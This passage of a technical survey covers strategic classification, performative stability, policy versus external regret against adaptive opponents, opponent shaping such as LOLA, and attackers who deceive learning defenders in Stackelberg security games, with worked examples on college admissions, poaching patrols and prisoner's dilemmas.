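This method may need many deployments. For general convex losses, its guarantee requires a number of deployments proportional to 1/δ² to reduce the error to δ, so an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. A large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore give a second algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models. It needs roughly d log(1/δ) deployments for a model with d parameters, so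 each tenfold reduction in error adds a fixed number of deployments. They prove that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the designer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to obtain a single stable model.

Stability does not guarantee a low loss. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest loss of any model once subjects respond, much as the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem earns the least. Standard regret has the same weakness, so *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses Stackelberg regret, a form of policy regret for classifiers.

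Farina and Perdomo also assume that people respond to the model drawn from the mixture, not to the odds of drawing it. A college using their method would have to draw a cutoff each year and announce it before applicants decided whether to get coaching. If applicants knew only the odds, they would respond differently, and the result would not apply to the data they produced. In the security games, by contrast, the defender had to hide the draw.

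### The burden on qualified applicants

The cutoff of 0.8 makes no errors, but half of the qualified applicants must pay for coaching that teaches them nothing useful. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the minimum a qualified person would have to spend to pass, averaged over all qualified people. In the example, the burden is zero at a cutoff of 0.6, about 0.06 at 0.7 and 0.25 at 0.8.

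"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger social burden. The proof covers any cost function under which looking better qualified always costs more and looking worse costs nothing. Among the cutoffs worth considering, the Stackelberg solution is the most accurate and imposes the largest burden.

Total spending on coaching is the same at all three cutoffs, because a fifth of applicants buy it at each one, at an average price of 0.5. The buyers are all unqualified at a cutoff of 0.6 and all qualified at 0.8, so raising the cutoff shifts the expense from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

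A designer who cares about both errors and burden may prefer an intermediate cutoff. Suppose each wrong admission does harm of 0.5. The harm from wrong admissions plus the spending by qualified applicants is then 0.1 per applicant at a cutoff of 0.6, 0.075 at 0.7 and 0.1 at 0.8. The best cutoff is therefore 0.7, but if each wrong admission does harm of 1 or more, 0.8 is best.

The burden may also differ between groups. If coaching costs one group 10 per unit instead of 5, perhaps because its members live far from any tutor, they can gain only 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.8, the college rejects a quarter of the group's qualified members, and the group's social burden is 0.5, twice that of the other group. At a cutoff of 0.7, the two burdens differ by only about 0.06. Milli and colleagues prove that such gaps widen as the designer becomes more accurate, and they illustrate this with American credit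 scores.

Honest people avoid this burden if the two classes are far enough apart. If no applicant had a true score between 0.5 and 0.7, a cutoff just above 0.7 would keep out everyone below the gap, and almost nobody above it would have to alter their features to pass. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies people who arrive one at a time and whose classes are separated by a margin. Under the paper's conditions, one of its algorithms makes only finitely many mistakes and prompts only finitely many people to alter their features. An earlier method, the strategic perceptron, can prompt alterations indefinitely.

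### People who do not best-respond

The cutoff of 0.8 relies on applicants doing what benefits them most. If only some of those who would benefit from coaching buy it, the college wrongly rejects qualified applicants who don't. Let g be the share who buy it, and suppose g is the same at every score. A cutoff of 0.8 then wrongly rejects 20% × (1 − g) of all applicants, whereas a cutoff of 0.6 wrongly admits 20% × g. Anticipating coaching therefore leads to fewer wrong decisions only if more than half of those who would benefit from it buy it.

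*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of failure over-defence, because the designer guards against changes that people don't make. In under-defence, people change more than the designer expected. For example, applicants who overrate the value of a place might raise their scores by 0.3, and a cutoff of 0.8 would then wrongly admit a tenth of all applicants.

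To predict such behaviour, Lv and colleagues use prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In their model, people give losses more weight than gains (2.25 times as much by default), exaggerate small chances of success, and judge outcomes against a rough idea of where they stand. If applicants weighed the price of coaching that heavily and had no other bias, they would pay at most 0.44 for a place worth 1. Coaching could then raise their scores by only about 0.09, and the most accurate cutoff would be about 0.69 instead of 0.8.

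Lv and colleagues trained one classifier to expect rational responses and another to expect those of their model, and compared them on six datasets. The accuracies for three of these were:

| Dataset | Classifier expects | Rational responses | Biased responses | Mostly biased (20% rational) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Rational responses | 78.5% | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| Adult | Biased responses | 75.3% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
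| Credit | Rational responses | 76.1% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Credit | Biased responses | 77.0% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| Spam | Rational responses | 83.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Spam | Biased responses | 82.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% |

Across all six datasets, the classifier designed for biased responses was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate when the responses were biased. When they were rational, it usually lost little accuracy, though it lost about three points on the Adult data. The researchers simulated all the responses, and based the biased ones on the same kind of psychology they had built into their method. The experiments show that a wrong model of the response can reduce accuracy, but they can't show that this model is right about real applicants. Lv and colleagues describe a way to estimate the model's parameters from pairs of original and altered features, but a designer seldom has such pairs.

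### Gaming and real improvement

So far, coaching has raised scores without making anyone better qualified. This assumption is standard in strategic classification, but it is often wrong. Suppose instead that studying improves applicants as much as it raises their scores. With a cutoff of 0.6, applicants who start between 0.4 and 0.6 study until they are qualified, and the college admits 60% of applicants and makes no errors. With a cutoff of 0.8, it admits only 40%, because those who start between 0.4 and 0.6 give up. Half of those it admits were already qualified and studied only to reach the cutoff.

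The college can't tell coaching from studying by the scores alone, because both produce a crowd at the cutoff and a gap below it. It can tell them apart only by how the students do later. If it mistakes studying for gaming, it will raise the cutoff and discourage the people who would have improved.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) uses cause and effect to distinguish adaptations that change the real outcome from those that change only the prediction. For example, an insurer predicts whether a driver will make a claim from the car's colour and number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Adding safety features therefore lowers both the predicted and the real risk, while choosing a colour associated with fewer claims lowers only the predicted risk.

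If the insurer predicts claims only from their direct causes, drivers can't lower their premiums by changing something that has no effect on their risk. The relationship between these causes and the outcome also stays the same however drivers respond. In the simplest case, where the outcome is a fixed function of its causes plus independent noise, the insurer's average squared error doesn't change. The insurer therefore has this guarantee before deployment, without knowing how much money or effort the changes would take.

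Using only causes also discards useful information. For example, a lender could use a missed payment in another bank's records to judge whether an applicant is in financial trouble. The missed payment is an effect of the trouble, not a cause, but the applicant can't alter the record. Kühne and colleagues recommend a larger set of features, the stable blanket, which can include such effects but leaves out any that people can manipulate and anything those affect in turn. They prove that for two common kinds of opponent objective, predictions from the stable blanket are at least as accurate as predictions from the causes alone.

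The designer must know which features people can change, and must know the causal structure or learn it from data gathered under several conditions. A mistake about either can make gaming possible again. For example, the number of safety features in a car affects the risk of an accident, but the number a driver enters on a form does not, so the insurer has to inspect the car.

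## Learning against an opponent that remembers

A burglar, a smuggling ring or a rival firm may deal with the same agent for years and react to things it did long ago, whereas an applicant who games a college's cutoff usually applies only once. If the agent doesn't know the response map in advance, it has to learn it from an opponent who is reacting to its experiments. How well the agent can do depends largely on how long the opponent remembers those experiments.

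### What external regret leaves out

Researchers call the standard measure of regret external regret. In round t, the agent takes an action X_t and suffers a loss f_t(X_1, …, X_t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything it has done so far. Its external regret over T rounds is

E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)].

The first term is the agent's expected loss. The second replaces only the latest action in each round with the best fixed action y, so the opponent still responds to the agent's earlier actions. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T.

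Against an opponent that reacts, an algorithm can achieve low regret by behaving badly. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds an action the opponent always punishes with a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the agent does then, and repeats that action forever. The algorithm suffers the worst possible loss in every round after the first, but its regret stays low because any other action in those rounds would have incurred the same loss, as punishment for the round before.

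For example, a negotiator who insults the other side every day gets a bad deal every day. Being polite on any one day would come too late to improve that day's deal, so the negotiator's external regret is close to zero.

Policy regret instead supposes that the agent had used the alternative from the start:

E[Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

If an always polite negotiator would have lost 0.2 a day, the insults added about 800 to the total loss over 1,000 days, and policy regret includes this added loss. The two measures agree when the opponent is oblivious.

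### Why no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret

Policy regret is a better measure, but no algorithm can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary who judges the agent by its first move and never forgets it:

1. The adversary picks an action y that the agent's algorithm takes in the first round with some probability p above zero.
2. The first round costs the agent nothing. If it took y, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it took anything else, it never loses.
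3. The agent's expected loss is therefore p(T − 1).
4. An agent that always took some other action would have lost nothing, so policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to time.
5. External regret is zero, because in any single round all actions cost the same.

With two actions, the algorithm must take one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so the adversary can always force an expected policy regret of (T − 1)/2. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) proves the same bound for systems whose internal state persists after a change of settings. A better algorithm can't avoid this regret, because the agent must choose its decisive first action before it has any evidence about the opponent.

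Few opponents are this unforgiving, but extortionists who learn of a single payment come close.

A less extreme adversary can defeat a particular algorithm, such as EXP3, by setting each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. Arora and colleagues report that EXP3 then ends up choosing evenly among its options, so with ten options it loses about 0.1 in every round. If an agent had stuck to one option, its losses would have shrunk towards zero, because the adversary would have calculated that EXP3 was becoming less likely to choose an option that kept losing.

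### Holding each action for a block of rounds

Learning becomes possible if the opponent forgets older actions. An opponent has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current action and the m before it. A fee for changing suppliers, for instance, requires a memory of one round.

Arora and colleagues convert any no-regret algorithm into one that handles such opponents. The agent divides time into blocks of τ rounds, with τ longer than m. The algorithm chooses an action, the agent repeats it for the whole block, and the algorithm then receives the block's average loss as if it had played a single round. If m is 5 and τ is 100, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous action during the first five rounds of a block. In the other 95, it remembers only the current action, so the agent's losses are the same as if it had always used that action.

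If R(J) is the most external regret the original algorithm can have after J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each of which counts for τ rounds. The second allows for up to m misleading rounds in each block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. For algorithms like EXP3, R(J) is roughly √J, so the first term is about √(Tτ). Longer blocks increase this term, because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn, but they reduce the number of misleading rounds. With a million rounds and m = 1, leaving out constants and the small third term:

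| Block length | Blocks | Regret from learning | Misleading rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 103,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32,600 |

The best block length is around T^(1/3), or 100 rounds. Policy regret is then on the order of T^(2/3), or 10,000, compared with √T, or 1,000, for external regret. Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method existed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* cites a 2014 proof by Ofer Dekel and others that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) when the agent sees only the losses of the actions it takes.

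The constants matter in practice. For EXP3 with two options and an opponent with a memory of ten rounds, the main term of the bound is about 235,000 over a million rounds, or nearly a quarter of the largest possible loss. Over a billion rounds, that share falls to about 2%. These are worst-case limits, and the agent may do much better, but the guarantee alone is of little use to a defender who will face an opponent only a few thousand times.

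The agent doesn't need to know m to use the method. If it knows m, it can ignore the first m rounds of each block and choose a better block length. In one class of problems, this makes the bound grow with the cube root of m instead of linearly.

### Other limits on the opponent

Assuming that the opponent has a fixed memory is crude, since people usually forget gradually. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead lets the opponent remember everything, provided that a different history would have changed its behaviour only slightly. This assumption fits drivers who slowly revise their opinion of a make of car, but excludes the adversary in the impossibility proof, who punishes a single early action forever.

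Other work limits how often the agent changes its behaviour. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) shows that a form of regret that accounts for the opponent's memory is at most a simpler form of regret plus a penalty for switching strategies. In *Where Should Learning Live?*, a "lazy" learner keeps its current action with probability e^(−ηd), where η is the learning rate and d is the loss the action would have incurred in the latest round if the agent had used it from the start. With η = 0.1, it keeps the action about 90% of the time when d is 1, and always when d is 0. Unlike the block method, this rule requires the agent to learn d for every action after each round. *Where Should Learning Live?* also notes that switching less can hurt as well as help, since a slow learner may keep a bad action for longer.

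### Can one algorithm achieve both kinds of low regret?

Some opponents have no memory but see the agent's current rule before they act, as people do in the standard model of strategic classification. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) measures performance in this setting by Stackelberg regret. This is the learner's loss minus the loss the best fixed classifier would have had if people had responded to it.

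They prove that a learner can't always have low external regret and low Stackelberg regret at once. Their proof uses two classifiers, h and h', with these error rates:

| | People respond to h | People respond to h' |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner uses h** | 20% | 90% |
| **Learner uses h'** | 5% | 25% |

h' makes fewer errors than h on people's altered features, whichever classifier they responded to. A learner with low external regret must therefore use h' almost all the time, and h' errs in 25% of cases when people respond to it. Always using h would reduce the error rate to 20%, because people would respond to h instead. But the learner would then have an external regret of 15 errors per 100 people, since h' would have erred in only 5% of cases on the same altered features. The choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

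*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that a similar conflict arises when the opponent has a short memory. Its example can be retold with a trader whose customers remember his last two offers. If both were honest, another honest offer earns him 1/2, and cheating earns him 1. If either was dishonest, nobody buys from him and he earns nothing.

A trader who is always honest earns 1/2 per round, which is the most anyone can average in the long run. His external regret over T rounds is still T/2, because he could have earned twice as much in any single round by cheating. To keep external regret low, he has to cheat nearly every time customers trust him. After each cheat, he needs two honest offers to regain their trust, so he can cheat at most once in three rounds and averages no more than 1/3. His policy regret is therefore at least about T/6.

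Low external regret is therefore not a safe second-best goal when opponents are expected to respond. In both examples, every algorithm that achieves it misses the better policy.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, Grinder, designed to achieve low Stackelberg regret directly. The learner never sees anyone's true features, but it is given a limit, δ, on how far people can move them. A person's report under any other classifier would therefore have been within 2δ of the one they made. If a classifier's boundary is more than 2δ from that report, the learner can work out how it would have classified the person. Grinder uses these inferences to divide the possible classifiers into regions and to learn about many of them from each person. Its Stackelberg regret grows roughly with √T, although the bound gets worse as the regions get smaller. Grinder doesn't need blocks, because people respond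 to each new rule at once.

### When both players are learning

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* argues that external and policy regret are less likely to conflict when the opponent is pursuing its own interests. It proves that if both players use no-regret algorithms that are also stable, both have low policy regret as well as low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few rounds of play would barely change what it does next, as is the case for EXP3.

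The proof is short. In a game of T rounds, such an algorithm changes its probabilities by only about 1/√T per round, so a change in the other player's last m actions shifts those probabilities by about m/√T. Over the whole game, these shifts add up to about m√T, which grows more slowly than T.

The reassurance is limited, because this version of policy regret changes only the agent's last m actions in each round. In the game with rows a and b from the discussion of commitment, two no-regret players learn to play a and c, so the leader gets 1 a round instead of the 2 or so it would have got by playing b from the start. This version of policy regret doesn't include that loss, because playing b for only a few rounds would hardly have affected a slow learner. Two learners with low regret of both kinds can still miss the benefits of commitment.

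### Opponents whose response rule the agent can learn

The block method allows the losses to change arbitrarily from one round to the next. An agent can do better if the opponent always follows the same rule. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games in which each player sees only part of the situation, as when a company defends a network without seeing everything an intruder does. The opponent's behaviour in each episode depends on the agent's last m policies through a fixed rule, which the agent has to learn along with how the rest of the world works. Arora's algorithm runs in stages:

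1. It finds all the models of the world and the opponent that fit the data so far nearly as well as the best one.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest value under any of these models, counting the opponent's response to that policy.
3. It runs the policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent has time to settle.
4. It keeps running the policy for up to 2, 4, 8 or more episodes, doubling the limit at each stage, but stops early if the data contradict the model that made the policy look good.

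The early stop is necessary because the second step is optimistic and favours policies the agent knows little about. Arora shows that without the stop, a single bad choice could last for a fixed share of the whole game.

Policy regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Over a million episodes, at most about 21 stages can run to their full length, compared with 10,000 blocks under the earlier method. Early stops can add many more stages, but the extra regret doesn't change the overall rate. Arora also proves that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √T in general, even against an opponent who never reacts.

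An extension covers opponents whose memory fades by a factor γ with each episode. The agent must then wait about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes after each change of policy, where T is the total number of episodes. With γ = 0.9 and T = 1,000,000, the wait is about 145 episodes.

These guarantees require the opponent's response to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. A thief who follows the quantal response model meets this condition, but one who switches doors as soon as another becomes slightly more profitable does not. The agent must also start with a family of models that includes the true one. Arora's results concern how much data the agent needs, not how much computation. Even with a known model, finding the best policy in a partially observed world is PSPACE-complete, so it is generally impractical for large problems.

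### Opponents who take time to re-adapt

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies banks that pool their estimates of which transfers are criminal. A regulator freezes suspicious transfers. Money launderers see which ones it froze and respond after a delay, for instance by splitting large payments into smaller ones.

Ni and colleagues cite the impossibility result for policy regret and bound external regret instead. Their bound has one term that grows with √T and another proportional to δT(1 − γ)², where δ is the launderers' delay and γ is a discount factor in the scheme that rewards banks for early, accurate warnings. With δ = 5 and γ = 0.9, the second term stays at 0.05 per period, ignoring constants, however long the regulator learns. It also grows with the delay, although one would expect slow opponents to be easier to handle.

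A delay alone does not limit the launderers' effective memory, although Ni and colleagues say that this delay does. The adversary in the impossibility proof could wait a month before starting its punishment, and policy regret would still grow in proportion to time. Delay helps a defender who can profit from a new policy before opponents adjust, but low external regret doesn't show how well the policy will do after they adjust.

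They also simulated two days of adaptation on artificial bank data. Adaptive launderers reduced a fixed rule's detection score by 13.7%, compared with 1.2% for the banks' reward scheme with γ = 0.9. The simulated launderers could only split payments or make them less often, so the test is weak evidence of how either approach would perform against people who could invent other methods.

### Opponent shaping

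In the methods described so far, the agent waits to see how the opponent responds. In opponent shaping, the agent predicts how the opponent learns and chooses its policy partly for its effect on the opponent's next learning step. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known method of this kind. Earlier methods predicted the opponent's next learning step and found the best reply to it. LOLA also accounts for how the agent's own policy can change that step.

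Let θ_1 and θ_2 be the parameters of the agent's and the opponent's policies, and L_1 and L_2 their losses. An ordinary learner adjusts θ_1 to reduce L_1(θ_1, θ_2), as if θ_2 were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to reduce L_1(θ_1, θ_2 + Δθ_2), where

Δθ_2 = −α∇_2L_2(θ_1, θ_2)

is the step that an ordinary learner with learning rate α would take in the opponent's place. The symbols ∇_1 and ∇_2 stand for the slope with respect to each player's parameters. With β as the agent's own learning rate, *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) gives the approximate update as

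Δθ_1 = −β[∇_1L_1 + (∇_1Δθ_2)ᵀ∇_2L_1].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary one. The second multiplies the agent's influence on the opponent's next step by the effect of that step on the agent's loss.

Suppose a shop employs an investigator for a fraction x of the week, at a cost of x. Thieves steal at a rate y, which costs the shop 10y. The investigator catches thieves after the theft but recovers nothing, so the shop's loss is x + 10y. Thieves gain 1 − 2x per theft on average, so with α = 0.1 their next learning step changes y by 0.1(1 − 2x).

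An ordinary learner sees that each unit of x costs 1 and has no immediate effect on theft, so it cuts the investigator's hours. A LOLA agent calculates its loss after the thieves' next step:

x + 10[y + 0.1(1 − 2x)] = 10y + 1 − x.

This falls as x rises, so the agent increases the hours. LOLA thus moves from V(π', R(π)) towards V(π', R(π')), but it counts only one step of the response. If α were 0.04, the reduction in theft after one step would not pay for the investigator, and the agent would cut the hours even if many steps would make the investigator worthwhile.

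### Tit for tat and its limits

The main test of LOLA was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version that *LOQA* (2024) uses, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better in any single round, and two ordinary learners usually end up defecting every time.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents learned something close to tit for tat. They usually cooperated after the other player had cooperated and defected after it had defected. In the long run, an opponent who always defects against tit for tat loses 2 a round, while one who always cooperates loses 1. An opponent who learns only from its own losses therefore learns to cooperate, and both players benefit.

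This success depends on LOLA's model of the opponent. The basic method needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each updates as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return, which *COLA* calls "arrogant" behaviour.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA agents can leave a Nash equilibrium they have already reached. Neither player can gain there by changing its own policy alone, but the shaping term may not be zero, so each agent moves as if the other will give way. *Stable Opponent Shaping* addresses this by mixing LOLA with a more cautious method that has stronger convergence guarantees. Later shaping algorithms can still be stubborn, as LOQA was in the game of Chicken.

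### Is shaping manipulation?

LOLA's update is designed to reduce only the agent's own loss. In the prisoner's dilemma this happens to help the opponent too, but in another game the same update might lead an opponent to learn to accept a bad bargain.

An experiment outside the LOLA literature suggests that software can shape people in both ways. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how volunteers learned in simple games, then trained a second program to steer the imitation. The second program could also steer real people. In a game about trust, a program rewarded for its own earnings learned to build trust and then exploit it, while one rewarded for fairness guided people towards more equal earnings. In another game, the program was trained to get people to press one of two buttons,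 but had to allot the same number of rewards to each. It used up the other button's rewards when people were unlikely to press it.

A useful test of the influence is whether it would still work if the opponent knew about it. Tit for tat and the shop's investigator both work at least as well when the opponent knows about them. The trick with the buttons would probably fail. A defender that shapes opponents through an announced policy acts much like a Stackelberg leader, while one that exploits flaws in how people learn is closer to a fraudster. But openness alone doesn't make influence acceptable, because an extortionist's threat is also open.

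Opponents can shape a learning defender too. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies how much a strategic player can gain from a no-regret learner with a fixed learning rate η. In one construction, the player keeps the learner switching between two best responses every few rounds and gains on the order of ηT over T rounds. With η = 0.01 and a million rounds, that is about 10,000, ignoring constants. The paper suggests, without proving it, that a cost for switching would reduce or eliminate this gain. But slowing the defender down won't always protect it, because a learner that is slow to abandon a bad action gives the opponent longer to profit from it.

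## Opponents who mislead a learning defender

Most algorithms for learning what an opponent wants assume that he chooses whatever benefits him most in each round. But if the defender is studying his attacks, a thief or poacher who expects to return has a reason to accept a worse result now, so that the defender misjudges what he wants and plans later defences on that basis.

### A poacher who poses as another

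*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "imitative deception" for the simplest way to mislead a learning defender. Each opponent has a type, meaning a full set of payoffs, and the defender knows which types exist but not which one it faces. The opponent behaves exactly as some other type would, so the defender learns the false type and commits to the best policy against it.

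In their example, rangers can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher raids one. Black-market prices change during the year, so the poacher is equally likely to be either of two types. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2. Type B gains 1 from either. Either type loses 1 if caught. The defender loses 1 from a successful raid, and gains 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 or 0.99 in area 2.

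If the rangers are in area 1 with probability x, type A expects 3(1 − x) − x from raiding area 1 and x/3 − (1 − x) from raiding area 2. Both are zero at x = 3/4, which is the best patrol against type A. Under the favourable tie-breaking rule, he raids area 1, and the defender's expected payoff is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The best patrol against type B spends half its time in each area and gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.

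| True type | Behaves as | Time in area 1 | Defender expects | Poacher really expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | B | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 3/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A type A poacher gains 1 by posing as type B, while a type B poacher gains nothing by posing as type A. Every poacher therefore behaves like type B, and the defender earns 0, the same as if it had split its time evenly from the start.

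The pretence lowers the poacher's payoff while the defender is still learning. Suppose the rangers test him by spending 60% of their time in area 1. Type B would raid area 2. Type A would rather raid area 1, where his expected payoff is 0.6, but to pass as type B he has to raid area 2, where it is −0.2. He therefore loses 0.8 in each such test, but in each later round under the wrong patrol he gets 1 more than he would have got by being honest.

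Deception can occasionally help the defender too. Gan and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which honest players both defect and lose 2. If the follower convinces the leader that he likes mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both lose only 1. (This works if the leader has to commit to a single action. A leader who could randomise would cooperate only half the time, and the follower would gain nothing from the lie.)

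### Faking any payoffs at all

The poacher could pose only as a type on the defender's list. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower fake any payoffs. They prove that he can find the fake payoffs that benefit him most in polynomial time.

One of their examples can be restated as a sale. A buyer values an item at 1 and has an alternative worth 0.5 to him, so the seller's best price is 0.5. If he refuses every price above 0.01, as though his alternative were worth 0.99, a seller who learns from his refusals ends up charging 0.01, and the buyer gains 0.99 instead of 0.5. Pretending that the alternative is worth 1 would be a mistake, because no positive price would then seem to sell and the seller would have no reason to prefer a low one. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower, here the buyer, can always avoid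 this kind of ambiguity at an arbitrarily small loss to himself.

If the leader learns by trying policies and observing the responses, the follower can bring about exactly those outcomes that give the leader at least its maximin value, which is the amount it can guarantee itself against any opponent. Suppose the follower wants the leader to choose policy π so that he can respond with action j. He answers π with j, and every other policy with the action that is worst for the leader. The leader then concludes that π is its best policy, provided that π and j give it at least its maximin value. If they gave it less, the leader would prefer its maximin strategy.

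In the poaching example, the defender's maximin value is −0.0025. By this rule, a type-A poacher could get at most 1.005 by faking any payoffs. He already gets 1 by posing as type B, so having more types to imitate would gain him at most 0.005.

Algorithms that learn from best responses come with guarantees on how quickly they find the leader's best commitment. Against a deceptive follower, however, they find the best commitment for a game the follower has invented. More queries make that answer more precise, but no more relevant to the real game. The leader is still guaranteed only the maximin value, which it could have secured without learning anything.

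A leader cannot rely on impossible answers to expose a deceptive follower. Real best responses follow a pattern. For example, a poacher who raids area 1 when the rangers are there 50% of the time, and also when they are there 60% of the time, should raid it at 55% as well. The crude threat to do the worst for the leader everywhere except at π can break this pattern, but Birmpas and colleagues construct a set of responses that follows it and works just as well for the follower.

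The follower in this work has to know the leader's payoffs, which a real poacher might only guess. The work also counts only what he earns after the learning ends, leaving out what he loses by answering falsely during it. That omission doesn't matter if the game lasts long enough, but it matters a great deal for an impatient opponent.

### Honest attackers in a misleading order

A defender can also be misled when every attacker responds honestly. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a sequence of attackers that repeatedly misleads a defender who, in each round, uses the policy that would have earned the most against all the attackers so far.

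One guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1/4 from a successful attack on either, and gains 1/4 for stopping an attack on target 1 or 1 for stopping one on target 2. Attackers of the first type prefer target 2, and attackers of the second type prefer target 1. Some attack a single target and others attack both. Only two policies matter here: always guarding target 2, and guarding it two-thirds of the time. The attackers arrive in a cycle of six rounds:

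| Round | Attacker | Better policy on past record | "Always" earns | "Two-thirds" earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second type, one target | Tie | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| 2 | Either type, both targets | Two-thirds | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Either type, both targets | Always | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | First type, one target | Always | −0.25 | 0.58 |
| 5 | Either type, both targets | Two-thirds | 0.75 | 0.50 |
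| 6 | Either type, both targets | Two-thirds | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Either policy earns 2.5 per cycle if the defender sticks to it. A defender who follows the record earns at most 1.92, even if it happens to choose well in the tied round. The single attack, in round 4, comes when "always" has the better record, and it makes "two-thirds" look better for the next two rounds, when it is worse. After six rounds the two policies are tied again and the cycle can restart. The defender therefore loses at least 7/12 per cycle, or about 97,000 over a million rounds. In a second construction, there is one type of attacker and only the number of targets varies. Either fixed policy would earn 6.75 over its 13-round cycle, while the defender earns at most 4.5.

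Somebody would have to arrange such a sequence. An enemy could do so against a predictable learner, but self-interested criminals may have no reason to. If the first type makes all the double attacks, the attackers in the six-round cycle together earn 3.67 per cycle, the same as they would earn against a defender that always used "two-thirds".

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to make the learner less predictable. Before each round, their algorithm adds random amounts to the recorded frequencies and then computes the best policy for the altered record. When two policies are nearly tied, the noise decides between them, so nobody can time attacks to exploit the choice. The expected regret is at most

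4CF√(K(F + 1)T),

where T is the number of rounds, C is the most attackers that can arrive in one round, F is the most targets that one attacker can hit, and K is the number of types. For the game above this is about 19,600 over a million rounds, or a fifth of what the predictable defender loses.

This guarantee requires the defender to know every type's payoffs and to see, after each round, which types came and how many targets each one attacked. Attackers must respond honestly to the policy in force. The sequence can depend on everything so far, but not on the noise the defender is about to draw. A second algorithm needs only the total number of attacks on each target, and its regret also grows with √T, but its guarantee applies only to a sequence fixed before play begins. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on √T in general.

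Neither algorithm protects against the poacher. If a type-A poacher behaves like type B in every round, the record shows only type B, and regret is measured against the best fixed policy for that false record. The guarantee also treats the sequence of attackers as fixed. Unlike policy regret, it doesn't account for how that sequence would have changed if the defender had behaved differently.

### Announcing a response to each type

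As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a menu of policies, one for each type the opponent might appear to be. The opponent sees the menu and then chooses which type to imitate.

In the poaching example, the best menu differs from naive learning only in how the rangers respond to an apparent type B. Against an apparent type A, they still spend 3/4 of their time in area 1. Against an apparent type B, they spend very slightly more than half their time there, so that a real type B raids area 2 instead of area 1. This lowers the defender's payoff by 0.005 whenever the poacher really is type B. But a type-A poacher who wants to pass as type B must now also raid area 2, where he expects −1/3, so he prefers to behave honestly and get 0. The defender gets 0.2475 on average, compared with 0 under naive learning and 0.25 if every poacher were honest without an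 incentive.

The favourable tie-breaking rule is harmless in the ordinary Stackelberg model, but this menu would have failed under it. Here the defender does better by steering type B towards the response the defender likes slightly less.

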